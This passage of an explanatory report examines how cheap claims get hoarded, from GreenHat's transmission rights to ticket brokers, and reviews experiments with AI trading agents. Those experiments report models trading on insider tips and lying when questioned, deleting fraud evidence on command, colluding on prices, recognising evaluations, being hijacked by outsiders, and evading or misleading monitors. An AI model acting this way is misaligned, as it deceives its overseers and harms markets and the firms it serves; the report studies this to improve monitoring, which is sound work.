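A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as Google's announcement in early 2008 that it would stop placing advertisements on newly registered names. But the largest fall came in the first month of the charge. The operators of .asia and .mobi did not adopt the higher charge until May 2009, and both domains had more deletions in April 2009 than in July 2008, although the numbers were small. ICANN's *Final Status Report to the GNSO Council on AGP Limits Policy Implementation* (2011) still credited the policy with the 99.7% reduction.

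### GreenHat's transmission rights

GreenHat Energy, a small Texas trading firm, found claims that were cheap because of a flaw in a formula. It traded financial transmission rights in the market run by PJM, which operates the power grid in 13 US states and the District of Columbia. Such a right pays its holder when grid congestion makes electricity more expensive at one point than at another, but the holder has to pay if the price difference goes the other way. Utilities use these rights as a hedge. The buyer only has to post collateral until the right settles, up to three years later.

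Enforcement staff at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US energy regulator, alleged that GreenHat chose rights by how little collateral each one required and made no serious attempt to forecast their value (FERC, *Order to Show Cause and Notice of Proposed Penalty*, 2021). GreenHat then sold other companies the few rights that had risen in price for $13.1 million, which its three owners kept. When GreenHat defaulted in June 2018, it had $559,447 in collateral against losses of about $179 million. PJM's other members had to cover the losses.

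PJM based its collateral formula on past prices. *Report of the Independent Consultants on the GreenHat Default* (Anderson and Wolkoff, 2019) found that GreenHat's required collateral fell to zero while its portfolio grew to 899 million megawatt-hours, which in 2018 was more than the next two largest portfolios combined. After a similar default about ten years earlier, a consultant had recommended basing collateral on expected future values and tying position limits to a trader's capital. PJM's members rejected or deferred both recommendations.

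Other traders noticed GreenHat early because PJM published enough data to work out its positions. One emailed a warning in January 2017. Another told PJM executives in February that GreenHat would lose $35 million to $40 million, while PJM's own system showed a possible loss of less than $2 million. PJM repeated the analysis, agreed with the trader and suspended GreenHat's trading on March 21.

PJM restored GreenHat's trading less than three weeks later, unsure whether its rules allowed the suspension. GreenHat said that a large company, which FERC staff identify as Shell, owed it $62 million, and offered to pledge the money. PJM never asked Shell about the debt, and FERC staff later concluded that it did not exist. The first draft of the pledge agreement would have allowed GreenHat only to sell, but the signed version let it keep buying. At least four market participants warned PJM over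 the whole period, and one internal reply was "GreenHat is OK, they are making money."

This accumulation ended when GreenHat could not pay its first bills, not through detection or a higher holding cost. Anderson and Wolkoff conclude that the loss would have been far smaller if PJM had declared a default when it first recognised the problem.

FERC found that GreenHat had broken the rules, and FERC's *All Civil Penalty Actions 2021* lists penalties of about $180 million against the firm and $25 million against each of two founders. One commissioner, James Danly, dissented, writing in *Commissioner James Danly Statement* that "skepticism about GreenHat's explanations is not proof." The case later settled for $181 million, Utility Dive reports. The founders' side neither admitted nor denied the allegations and agreed to pay only $1.4 million because it could not afford more. PJM and other grid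 operators tightened their credit rules.

If the staff are right, GreenHat had no private forecast, so a monitor that compared its stated beliefs with its purchases would have found little. The warning signs were the size of its portfolio and the distant settlement dates. An AI agent told to maximize its exposure per dollar of collateral could find the same kind of flaw without intending to default.

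### Queues for the power grid

A developer who wants to connect a US power plant to the grid has to join a queue while engineers study what the connection would require. A place in the queue used to cost little, and developers often learned the price of connecting only from the study, so it made sense to apply for several sites and build on the best one. According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, about 2,300 gigawatts of generation and storage were waiting at the end of 2024, well above the combined capacity of all the country's existing power plants. Developers had built only 13% of the capacity that joined the queues between 2000 and 2019. Many of the other projects were serious but failed for lack of permits or money, so the completion rate does not show how many applications were speculative.

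Grid operators could not tell which requests in their overlong queues were speculative, so in 2023 FERC's Order No. 2023 required developers to commit more money as they advanced. A developer must usually show control of 90% of the site when it applies, and pay a study deposit of up to $250,000 plus a readiness deposit twice as large. The amount at stake later rises to 5%, 10% and finally 20% of the developer's share of grid upgrade costs. A developer who withdraws late can lose much of this money if the withdrawal harms others in the queue.

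The total in the queues fell by about 12% during 2024. It is too early to attribute the drop to the order, because many operators had barely begun to apply it and some, including PJM, were not accepting new requests.

Data centres have since created a similar problem on the demand side. Requests from large electricity users in Texas, most of them for data centres, grew from about 63 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to more than 200 in late 2025 and kept growing in 2026. The late 2025 figure was over twice the highest demand the state's main grid had ever met. Developers often take one project to several utilities and build wherever they can get power first, so each utility may be planning for the same data centre. A 2025 Texas law requires large users to pay a study fee of at least $100,000 and to disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state. The disclosure makes it possible to check a developer's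 total requests across Texas utilities, but it does not cover requests in other states.

The electric utility AEP Ohio tried a much higher holding cost. From July 2025, new large data centres had to pay for at least 85% of the power they requested, for up to 12 years, even if they used less. The utility's list of proposed data centres then shrank from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Some of the missing 17 gigawatts were probably speculative, but some developers may have moved real projects to other states. A developer that honestly overestimates its needs now pays for power it does not use, which a large technology company can bear more easily than a start-up.

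### Land bought under other names

In 1964 and 1965, Disney bought about 27,000 acres near Orlando, Florida, for roughly $5 million, using companies with names such as Tomahawk Properties. It took options on large tracts before committing to buy them, so if it had failed to get enough land, it would have lost little more than the option payments.

Local newspapers noticed the buying and guessed at several possible companies. In October 1965, Emily Bavar of the *Orlando Sentinel* identified the buyer as Disney from an interview rather than from land records. She had asked Walt Disney about the rumours and found that he knew a surprising amount about the area. Land prices nearby then rose sharply, but the company already owned nearly all the land it wanted.

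Flannery Associates operated on a larger scale in Solano County, California. From 2018 it spent more than $800 million on over 50,000 acres of farmland, often paying several times the usual price. It bought mostly in its own name, so county records showed the purchases but not who owned Flannery. Local officials and members of Congress worried because the land lay on three sides of Travis Air Force Base, and federal officials spent months trying to identify the company's backers. In August 2023 journalists identified them as wealthy Silicon Valley investors who wanted to build a city.

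Flannery's sellers may have worked out earlier that someone needed their land. In May 2023 the company sued a group of landowners for $510 million, accusing them of conspiring to raise their prices. Rising prices are the natural defence against this kind of accumulation, because the last owners to sell can demand the most, but they did not stop Flannery, which was willing to pay. Local planning law was a bigger obstacle, because the investors needed voters' approval to build on the farmland. They withdrew their ballot measure in 2024.

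Requiring land buyers to reveal their owners would help neighbours and officials, but it would also cost honest developers money. Developers often hide their identity because a landowner who knows that a railway or factory needs one last field can hold out for an extreme price.

### Concert tickets and thousands of accounts

Ticket sellers already limit how many tickets each customer can buy, often to between four and eight. Brokers evade the limit by spreading their purchases over many accounts, as an agent could spread reservations over many yards. Brokers pay the full price of each ticket, so these claims are not cheap as reservations are. But artists often charge less than fans would pay, so brokers can still profit by reselling.

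Brokers also have to forecast demand. In 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Elite Events, a Georgia broker. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026), the broker had a "playbook" for finding events that would sell out fast, which included following social media trends, tracking artists' popularity with analytics software and watching resale prices. These methods produce a private forecast, not inside information. The complaint alleges that Elite Events exceeded the ticket limit at 2,431 events, bought 86,869 tickets to them and made more than $3.5 million in profit. For one concert, an owner emailed over fifty buyers telling them to "buy all we can" and to use new accounts, cards and email addresses if they had already bought tickets.

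The table lists four concerts from that complaint, and one by Taylor Swift from the FTC's 2025 lawsuit against another broker, Key Investment Group.

| Concert | Accounts | Tickets | Tickets per account | Posted limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor Swift | 49 | 273 | 5.6 | 6 |
| Tate McRae, Cleveland | 55 | 409 | 7.4 | 4 to 8 |
| Benson Boone, Rogers | 55 | 327 | 5.9 | 6 |
| Metallica, Blacksburg | 75 | 277 | 3.7 | 2 to 6 |
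| Megan Moroney, Bentonville | 223 | 242 | 1.1 | 4 to 6 |

Many of these purchases would have passed a check on each account, so the seller had to link accounts to detect the accumulation. In its 2025 lawsuit against Ticketmaster, the largest US ticket seller, the FTC alleges that the company had done this. The agency says an internal review found that five brokers controlled 6,345 accounts and held 246,407 tickets to 2,594 events. PYMNTS, a payments news site, reports that Ticketmaster had flagged brokers' use of thousands of accounts as early as 2018, but warned internally that stricter enforcement could do it serious economic harm.

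A monitor cannot assume that a seller who notices accumulation will report it, because the seller may profit from it. Ticketmaster can earn fees when it sells a ticket and again when a broker resells it, and a rental yard might be glad to sell forty rights to one customer. Ticketmaster's owner, Live Nation, denies that it tolerated abuse. In a letter to two senators, Live Nation (2025) said that fees on concert resales bring in less than 2% of its revenue and that the industry had long allowed brokers to hold several accounts. In September 2026 a judge refused to dismiss the FTC's case (Houghton, 2026, *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules*).

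The Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016 makes it illegal to bypass technical controls that enforce ticket limits. US Senator Blumenthal (2024) complained that the FTC had used it only once in eight years, against three brokers in January 2021. Enforcement has since increased, but the penalties may not deter much. Elite Events settled for $10.7 million in July 2026, and the FTC suspended all but $300,000, less than a tenth of the alleged profit, because the defendants could not pay.

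The scope of the Act is also in dispute. Key Investment Group says that it never used bots and that Congress wrote the Act to target malicious software. Live Nation argues that the Act bans defeating a technical control, not merely exceeding a limit. A similar law for generator reservations would miss an agent that booked one generator from each of forty yards, because the agent would not have to defeat any control.

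Bulk buying continues despite detection and cost. Hypebot's *The Bots Are Winning. Now Concerts Are Getting Canceled* (2026) reports that bots still delay presales and now contribute to cancellations. Live Nation says that Ticketmaster rejects 99.7% of the 25 million sign-ups it receives each day, which lets about 75,000 a day through. An unknown share of those come from brokers.

### Charging more for each extra claim

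A flat charge like the one that worked on domain tasters would work less well on an agent with a strong forecast. An agent that puts the chance of a power cut at 50% values each $5,000 payoff at $2,500, so the yards would have to charge more than $2,500 per right to deter it. The firm would then pay over $7,500 for the three rights it needs, instead of $600.

Charging more for each extra right puts more of the cost on large holders. The next table compares a flat fee of $200 with fees that start at $200 and rise by $20 or $150 for each extra right.

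| Buyer | Flat fee | Rising by $20 | Rising by $150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm, 3 rights | $600 | $660 | $1,050 |
| Hospitals, 20 rights | $4,000 | $7,800 | $32,500 |
| Agent, 40 rights | $8,000 | $23,600 | $125,000 |

With the $20 rise, an agent that puts the chance at 10% values a right at $500 and would stop at about 16. An agent that puts it at 50% would still buy all forty, since the last costs only $980. The $150 rise would stop the 50% agent at 16, but an agent that was certain of a power cut would buy 33. Higher fees therefore deter weak forecasters before they deter the agent with the best information. They also cost the hospitals $28,500 more, unless the hospitals are exempt.

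Refundable deposits burden honest buyers less, because they lose only the use of their money for a winter. But they cost a well-funded accumulator little. A fee on cancelled reservations, with a free allowance like ICANN's, is cheaper still for people who occasionally change their plans. It would apply to an agent that books hotel rooms and cancels them, but not to one that lets its generator rights expire. Charging for every unused right would cover both, but it would also penalise everyone who prepared for a power cut that never came.

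A badly designed formula for these charges can help accumulators like GreenHat and also hurt honest buyers. Anderson and Wolkoff found that PJM's formula required more collateral from some traders whose portfolios had gained value.

### Losing unused claims and proving who is buying

Busy airports instead discourage hoarding with a rule that an airline must normally use at least 80% of its take-off and landing slots in a season or lose them the next. When demand collapsed in early 2020, some airlines flew nearly empty planes to keep their slots. The rule would work badly for standby generators, because their holders are supposed to leave them unused in an ordinary week.

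A yard could instead cancel any reservation not used within a few hours of a power cut. That would free the 37 surplus generators if the agent had left them uncollected. An agent seeking a profit would collect them and rent them out again, so the yard would also have to ban transfers or cap the price. Ticketmaster similarly lets artists block resale for profit. An honest buyer who had reserved one generator too many could then pass it on to a neighbour only at cost, or not at all.

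Limits on each customer and fees that rise with each purchase also depend on knowing who the customer is. If forty yards each sell the agent one right, each yard charges only the $200 fee for a first purchase. To apply the limits or the higher fees, the yards would have to share their records and identify the firm behind each booking.

Identity checks also have drawbacks. Live Nation announced in October 2025 that it would allow each person or firm only one account and require a taxpayer number from resellers. International Business Times' *Ticketmaster May Ask for a Photo ID and Selfie Before Buying Tickets* (2026) reports that by August 2026 some buyers might also have to provide photo identification and a selfie, and describes users' worries about handing over biometric data. A hacking group has claimed it accessed the accounts of 560 million Ticketmaster customers. Strict checks can also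 inconvenience the families and church groups that, according to Live Nation, use several accounts to try for tickets to the same show.

A broker can still pay real people to buy tickets in their own names. Elite Events allegedly opened some of its accounts in the names of its employees and agents, who could have passed an identity check. The FTC's settlement is meant to prevent this by barring the company and its owners from paying for tickets with cards in anyone else's name.

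## Experiments with AI agents that trade and buy

AI agents have been tested in simulated markets and firms, which lets researchers control what each agent knows and repeat a test hundreds of times. These experiments can measure how often an agent misbehaves without being told to (its propensity) and how well a monitor detects misbehaviour. If researchers tell an agent to manipulate a market, they can still test the monitor, but they learn little about propensity.

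None of these experiments gives an agent both a foreseeable event and the ability to reserve goods for it, so they are only indirect evidence about what an agent would do with generator rights.

### Trading on a tip

*An AI bot performed insider trading and deceived its users* (Hogg, 2023) describes a demonstration at a UK AI summit in November 2023. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, showed how OpenAI's GPT-4 could commit insider trading. GPT-4 played an investment manager at a struggling fictional firm. It received a message about a surprise merger, with a warning that management would not be happy if it traded on the news.

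GPT-4 at first declined because of the risk. It then received messages saying that the announcement was hours away and that a downturn might put the firm out of business, along with the plea "We're all counting on you." GPT-4 made the trade, told its manager that it had relied on market information and internal discussion, and lied when the manager questioned it directly.

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) argues that GPT-4's trading on the tip is weak evidence about its own aims, because the prompt supplied both the role and the goal. Changing the instructions from encouraging profit to strongly discouraging insider trading also substantially changed how often GPT-4 traded on the tip. But real firms give their agents roles and goals too, so an agent that commits insider trading because of its assigned role is still dangerous.

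In *Chat Bankman-Fried*, Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues (2024) at the Bank of Italy applied the approach to a different scenario. Twelve models each played the chief executive of a firm that held customers' money, and the head of trading asked to use that money to cover a loan. Across 500 runs per model, OpenAI's o1-preview agreed 10% of the time and GPT-4o 100% of the time. Nine of the twelve models agreed in at least 75% of runs. The models often treated misuse of the money as one more risk to weigh against the possible gain.

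The researchers then varied seven features of the scenario, such as regulation and the executive's attitude to risk, in about 54,000 further runs per model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had agreed in 76% of the original runs, but its decisions depended on these features more than any other model's did. A model's misconduct rate in one setting may therefore be a poor guide to its rate in another.

*When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reran the insider-trading scenario on seven freely downloadable models, none of them a current leading system. It compared single agents with teams of three, in which one agent gathered information, one recommended a trade, and one made the decision and reported it. Single agents traded on the tip in 35.4% of runs and teams in 68.2%. Some of the gap may come from the job descriptions, since the information-gathering agent's job was to pass on both public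 and private market signals.

Single agents traded and then kept up a deception when questioned in 31.0% of all runs, and teams did so in 62.2%. These figures, divided by the trading rates, imply that about 88% of the single agents and 91% of the teams that traded on the tip were still lying at the end. A firm that asked a similar agent about its surplus generator rights could learn very little from the answer.

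Onyame and colleagues trained models on general examples of honesty, none of which involved insider trading. Persistent deception by teams then fell from 80% to 3% in one high-pressure setting where the agents also had instructions to act ethically.

### What newer models do

Tests of newer models in other scenarios have produced widely varying results. *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) tested 16 models in January 2026. The models were told to protect a fictional firm's profits and obey its chief executive, who then asked them to delete evidence of fraud and violence. Twelve models deleted it in at least half of their ten runs. GPT-5.2 never did, and tried to get help for the victim every time. The test measures whether agents will refuse such an order, not whether they would start such a scheme themselves.

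*ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave more recent models $100,000 to trade in a simulated market with explicit rules. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest average share of orders rejected for breaking a rule or an account limit, at 8.9%, compared with 11.5% for Claude Fable and 18.9% for Kimi K3. But Astra placed no orders in 42.5% of its sessions, and each of those counted as a rejection rate of zero. Excluding sessions without orders, the averages work out at about 15% for Astra, 13% for Fable and 23% for Kimi. Some of the rejected orders were honest mistakes, because the prompt left out facts the agent needed to comply.

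Agents can also collude. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents run six coffee firms for 90 simulated days. When two rival roasters had to meet a revenue target set by the researchers, GPT-6 Astra came up with a scheme and proposed it: they would sell goods back and forth at inflated prices so that both could report more revenue. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every such proposal, but other models often accepted.

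*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, in a simulated vending-machine business, emailed a rival agent to suggest common prices of $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Agents working for different firms might agree to divide up reservations in the same way. Such messages would at least give a regulator evidence of an agreement.

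A model that behaves well in a test may not do so in real work if it detected the test. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 identified its situation as an alignment evaluation in 14% of samples. Apollo Research could not rule out that GPT-5 behaves better in tests than elsewhere.

### The cost of limiting an agent's total orders

An aggregate check, which judges an agent's total instead of each order, can also hinder honest trading. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in a simulated exchange, over 1,440 sessions with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 240 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. The agents had legitimate jobs, either buying a fixed quantity cheaply or acting as a market maker, both buying and selling.

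Some sessions had no controls on orders. Others had per-order rules, which rejected any order that was too large, used too many price levels or would trade against the agent's own earlier orders. A third group had these rules plus a cap on the total quantity an agent could have waiting on each side of the market.

Fifteen sessions triggered a conduct alert, and in every one the agent had traded with itself. Sonnet did this in 10 of 30 sessions with no controls and no reminder about conduct, and in 2 of 30 with a one-sentence reminder. Traders can use self-trades to fake activity, but these look more like mistakes, since the agent's new order had matched one of its own older orders.

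With all the controls on, Sonnet's completed two-sided trading fell by about 15%. The aggregate cap caused only 9 of the 89 order rejections, while the limit on price levels caused 63 and the ban on self-trading caused 16. A firm that attributed the whole drop to the aggregate cap would greatly overestimate the cap's effect. Haiku, however, completed 5 percentage points less of its buying task with the aggregate cap.

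The researchers also tested the cap on simple scripted traders, setting it at either the quantity normally available at the best price or twice that quantity.

| Scripted trader | Looser cap | Tighter cap |
|---|---|---|
| Small market maker | Little or no effect | Little or no effect |
| Trader filling one large order on a schedule | Little or no effect | Completes 20 points less of the order |
| Patient market maker | 31% less volume | Almost no trading |
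| Large market maker | Slightly more volume | Almost no trading |

Lost volume can overstate the harm from a cap. Under the looser cap, the patient market maker traded 31% less, but its profit did not change detectably. The tighter cap shut out both of the larger market makers, whose ordinary work requires big positions. Hospitals in the generator market would face the same problem if the yards set one limit for everybody.

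### When no alerts means nothing

Both sets of controls eliminated the alerts for self-trading, but only because they rejected every order that could have caused one. Nandi and colleagues similarly prove that if the aggregate cap is lower than the total that triggers an alert, orders that pass the cap can never trigger that alert.

Suppose the firm blocks its agent from holding more than six generator rights and sets an alert for when it holds ten. The alert will never go off, even if the agent tries to buy forty every day. The firm would have to record the rejected attempts to find out what the agent was trying to do.

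Checks on single orders can miss patterns that are obvious in the total. In one scripted test, a rule that added orders together flagged all 40 sessions, while rules without this step flagged none. But an automated search found 24 strategies that avoided every written rule, including the one that added orders together, and none triggered an alert in any of 2,400 test sessions.

A detector trained on examples caught all 2,400. It also flagged 15 of 100 sessions by the large market maker, but none of 400 sessions by four other legitimate traders. A simpler detector based on the ratio of orders to completed trades caught 1,816 of the 2,400. Adding it to the trained detector only raised the false alarms for the large market maker from 15 to 23.

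The perfect detection rate comes from a narrow test. The 2,400 sessions repeat only 24 strategies, and the detector had trained on other strategies of the same general type. It relied most on a feature that all of these strategies shared, so it might miss a different kind of manipulation.

In 240 rounds separate from its 240 trading sessions, the researchers also asked Sonnet to design strategies that would evade surveillance. It declined every time and offered to help with detection instead. However, the researchers tried only one wording, which openly described manipulation. An agent that gradually collects generator rights while doing its job might never receive a request it recognises as wrong.

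### Verdicts on requests and verdicts on episodes

In *Your Agent Says Yes*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested an automated check on each agent action in a market full of manipulators. Ten copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 traded cryptocurrencies, launched their own tokens and exchanged messages. The researchers ran the market eight times, for 72 simulated hours each, with the check on in four runs. The check could allow a request, flag it without stopping it, or block it.

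The researchers assigned the agents their roles and told the one playing a wealthy trader to launch a token, recruit a promoter, attract small investors and plan an exit. The experiment therefore shows almost nothing about whether Claude would invent such a scheme, but it shows how the scheme appears when a check examines one request at a time.

Across the four runs, the check reviewed 5,435 requests, classed 2,878 of them as possible misconduct and blocked 503. It blocked 46% of the requests it classed as part of a pump-and-dump, a scheme to raise a price with hype and then sell, but only 11% of those it classed as coordinated manipulation, which depends on what several agents do. These figures do not measure accuracy, because the check assigned the categories.

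In one run, the wealthy trader launched a token called MOON and told the promoter that it held over 70% of the supply. The promoter publicly predicted that the price would rise three to five times, and a small investor bought. The check blocked a sale by the wealthy trader in hour 3 and four more between hours 49 and 52. In hour 53 it only flagged a similar request, and by the end of that hour the trader's MOON balance was zero. The records are not enough to prove that this request emptied the account.

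The check covered each agent's own recent messages but not those of other agents, so it could not connect the trader with the promoter. A record of the blocked sales and the trader's holdings would have provided more information. An aggregate check could also have detected the 70% share in the first hour, before anyone else bought. That share alone would have been weak evidence, since anyone who launches a token starts with most of it.

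The check flagged more than half of all requests as possible misconduct. That rate may be reasonable in a market where the researchers had told agents to cheat, but a firm could not investigate half of its purchases.

### Language models as monitors

A firm might use another AI model to monitor its agent's purchases. Luo and colleagues tested this with 900 labeled trading records, half from simulated manipulation. They measured precision, the share of a monitor's flags that were right, and recall, the share of the manipulation it caught.

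| Monitor | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 71% |
| Claude Fable | 75% | 75% |
| Kimi K3 | 60% | 92% |
| Simple trained detector | 90% | 90% |

The simple detector was a logistic regression on 17 features of the same records. It had an important advantage over the language models, because the researchers trained it on 900 labelled examples and gave the models none. Nobody has a comparable set of labelled examples of agents accumulating claims.

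The precision figures also depend on half the records showing manipulation. The simple detector wrongly flags roughly 10% of innocent records, so if only 10 in 100,000 agents were accumulating claims, almost all of its flags would be wrong.

The language models relied partly on account names. When Luo and colleagues replaced names that hinted at a trader's role with neutral ones, the models' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, fell by 8 to 18 percentage points. A monitor that looks for suspicious names could miss an agent whose account is called "purchasing".

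A trader's explanation could also mislead the monitor. Claude Fable wrongly approved 6% of prohibited orders when it saw only the order, the rules and the account. Adding the trader's reasons raised this to 15%. When Fable saw the reasons but was also told to check the order explicitly, the rate fell to under 2%. The other models showed no clear effect. A firm could therefore have its monitor count the generators before it reads the agent's reasons for buying them.

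### When an outsider directs the purchases

The agent that buys the claims may not be the one that foresees the event. *Beyond Direct Access* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies outsiders who trick an agent into using its owner's resources for them. Its test, ResourceHijackBench, contains 900 prompts designed to exploit resources such as computing power, budgets, account permissions and official identities.

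The attacks worked 70.0% of the time against Gemini 3.5 Flash and 89.6% against GPT-5.5, with two other models in between. Success rates for attempts to obtain the resource itself were 62 to 84 percentage points lower, depending on the model. For example, an agent might refuse to hand over a password but still use the account on the attacker's behalf. Each step can look like ordinary work, and is misuse because it serves the attacker's purpose.

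A rival could use the same method to make a firm's agent reserve generators. Even honest answers about the chance of a power cut would then reveal no private forecast, because the agent would not have one. A monitor that counted reservations would still detect them.

Zeng and colleagues reduced the average success rate in one setup from 84.1% to 23.6% by checking the requester's verified identity against a list of permitted uses. The agent still completed 89.3% of its authorised tasks, down from 90.4%. But this defence checks the initial request, so it would probably not stop an agent that received a legitimate request and then decided on its own to buy too much.

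### Agents with no economic instructions

In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) tested whether agents would develop economic relationships without being given a trading role or strategy. They placed six identical agents, running on GPT or DeepSeek models, in simulated worlds for up to 25 days. Each agent used 3 units of energy a day to stay active and could gain more by solving cybersecurity puzzles. There were only three puzzles a day, so the agents had to compete for them.

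In the 12 main worlds, where work was scarce, agents made 86 transfers of energy to each other, some of them loans, although two of the worlds had none. In a separate world with no work to compete for, agents talked and held elections but never transferred energy. In six of the main worlds, the agents elected a leader to assign the puzzles. These leaders gave themselves more work than elected leaders received when a computer assigned the puzzles at random, and the gap between rich and poor agents grew.

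Some agents traded votes for access to puzzles. A candidate's promise of work in return for a vote is a contingent claim because it has value only if the candidate wins. Zhang and Shang counted three completed trades of this kind in the six worlds where the leader assigned work, and five more in four worlds where running out of energy had no consequences. Agents in those four worlds made 36 promises of access to work. The researchers recorded nine as kept and one as clearly broken.

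The standard prompt told the agents to survive, which could explain some of their interest in resources. Removing that instruction in four worlds made little difference to how often agents helped others who were short of energy. This is some evidence that agents will seek control over something scarce without being told to. But the researchers supplied the elections, transfers and scarcity, and the agents could decide the outcome of an election themselves and did not have to foresee an outside event.

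### The missing test

CoffeeBench comes closest to the generator case. Its firms learn of a festival and a supply shock in advance, and they can store coffee beans for up to 60 days. But this information is public, and sellers deliver after one day, so a buyer cannot pay a small fee to reserve coffee for later. In the insider-trading scenario, the agent has private knowledge of a coming event but can only buy shares outright.

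A direct test would be fairly simple to build. Researchers could give an agent the firm's purchasing job, a mailbox and the chance to buy generator rights at $200 each. In one version, the mailbox would contain a confidential notice of a local power cut. In another, the notice would be about a power cut in a distant region where the firm could not use the rights, and in a third there would be no notice. The researchers would count how many rights the agent bought beyond the six the firm could reasonably need.

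If the agent bought more rights only when the power cut was local, that would suggest it was buying them for their value during the cut. Shkolnikov recommends a similar comparison for lies about insider trading. A trader who used a tip gains by denying it, but one who didn't gains nothing by falsely confessing. A model that favours only the useful lie therefore gives better evidence of deception than one that often says false things.

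If 5% of agents over-bought without a notice and 15% did so with one, about 140 runs of each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The runs need not cost much, since Nandi and colleagues paid $18.60 for all 1,680 of their trading sessions. Researchers could then apply a per-action check and an aggregate check to the same purchases to see which raised an alarm before the power cut, and how many generators the agent held by then.

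## What records of deployed AI agents show, and who holds them

In an experiment, researchers can see everything an agent reads, writes and buys. When a firm deploys an agent, the sellers, the payment company, the firm and the model's developer each keep only part of the record of what it does, and usually nobody combines the parts.

### How agents buy and trade for people

The US broker Robinhood (2026) opened its accounts to customers' own AI agents in May 2026. By late September, more than 150,000 customers had set up accounts for agents, which were using the broker's tools almost 30 million times a day, or about 200 times per account. Many of those uses were probably price requests rather than orders.

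Robinhood then announced agents that run inside its own app. The customer puts money in a separate account, picks a model and sets a strategy, and the agent cannot touch money held elsewhere. By default the customer must approve each trade, but can switch this off at any time. According to *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026), customers can choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models, so the company that handles the trades did not develop the model.

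These controls protect customers from large losses but would do less to stop accumulation. In a separate account, $8,000 would have been enough to buy all forty generator rights. Someone who approves forty small orders one at a time over a month may never look at the total. Robinhood also plans to offer agents outside data, including weather forecasts for spotting supply disruptions at $5 a month, so an agent could cheaply get the data it needs to make a private forecast.

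An agent that buys goods can use a wallet, a software account that holds money and applies a spending policy, such as a limit of $250 per purchase and $1,000 a day. Under those limits, the agent could buy five generator rights a day and have all forty in eight days. Free reservations would not pass through the wallet.

Payment protocols add a record of what the user authorised. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, has the user sign a digital "mandate". This can cover one basket of goods the user has seen, or set conditions for purchases the agent makes alone, such as product type and maximum price. The signature makes later changes easy to detect, so a payment company can check whether a purchase fell within the mandate. But if the firm had signed a mandate for standby equipment at up to $200 an item, all forty purchases would fall within it, and the record would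 show that the firm allowed each one but not whether it wanted forty.

### Following one deposit

Suppose the agent buys its 23rd right to rent a generator. It reads the firm's mailbox, fills in a rental yard's booking form and pays the $200 fee with the firm's card. The yard records the customer, the machine and the dates, while the payment company records the yard's name, the amount and the time.

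The firm operating the agent gets a receipt and a ledger entry. If it keeps detailed logs, it also has the emails the agent read and the reason the agent gave. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer may have the same text, depending on its contract with the firm and how long it keeps data. Regulators receive none of these records.

| Who | What they see of the deposit | What they miss | Could they add up all forty? |
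|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | Customer, machine, dates | Bookings at other yards | Only if one yard sold them all |
| Payment company | Payee, amount, time | What the fee bought, and any free reservations | The $8,000, but not the generators |
| Operator | Receipt, ledger entry and any agent logs | Other firms' agents | Yes |
| Model developer | Text the agent read and wrote, if the developer hosts the model and keeps the text | Bookings made with other developers' models | Possibly, if it can link the sessions |
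| Regulator | Usually nothing | Nearly everything | Only by demanding records from the others |

The operator is best placed to detect this because it has the ledger and knows it needs three generators. The payment company might notice that a firm with one regular rental yard had started paying several, but a $200 payment to a rental yard could just as well be for a day's use of a digger.

Share options would be easier to trace. A broker can see every option in a customer's account and could calculate the account's scenario value each evening, although an operator with accounts at three brokers could still keep the holdings at each one small.

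### Reconstructing one decision

Counting the generators reveals the accumulation but not the reason for it. In a survey of research on trading agents, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, asked what a reviewer would need to reconstruct a single decision. They list five things:

- the information the agent used, with times
- the reasoning it gave
- a link from the order to its purpose and authorisation
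- the version and settings of the model
- any human approval or override.

No study recorded all five items, and the most any study recorded was three. For the 23rd generator right, the most important item would be the information the agent used, because without it a reviewer could not tell whether the agent had read a public storm forecast or the utility's confidential notice.

The survey covers research, so banks and brokers may keep better records than academics do. Ren and colleagues also read some of the studies only in summary and call their coding provisional. But in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) found similar gaps in a separate field, research on attacks against agents. In the 22 studies they examined most closely, researchers often recorded the agent's state incompletely and paid less attention to threats that develop over a long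 time.

Firms that copy academic trading-agent designs may copy their weaknesses. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, checked the released code of seven designs and found that none enforced a position limit outside the language model. None could place real orders, so a firm would have to write the order-placing code itself and could add a limit there. Wang and Saxena also cite a Wolters Kluwer survey in which 72% of US banks lacked a kill switch for AI models or a procedure for reporting their failures.

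When several agents work together, a reviewer must also find out which one went wrong. The Who&When benchmark consists of tasks that teams of AI agents failed. Ren and colleagues report that the best method found the responsible agent in 53.5% of failures, but the decisive step in only 14.2%. The benchmark dates from 2025, so current models may do better. However, it depends on there being a decisive step to find, and an accumulating agent might instead make forty purchases that each look reasonable.

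A reviewer could also rerun a decision with one piece of information removed. If the agent buys the 23rd right with the utility's notice in the mailbox but not without it, the notice probably influenced the purchase. The firm would need many runs, because leading models in one study repeated their decisions on identical inputs only 50 to 96% of the time. Every run would have to use the version of the model that made the purchase, which the developer may have replaced by then.

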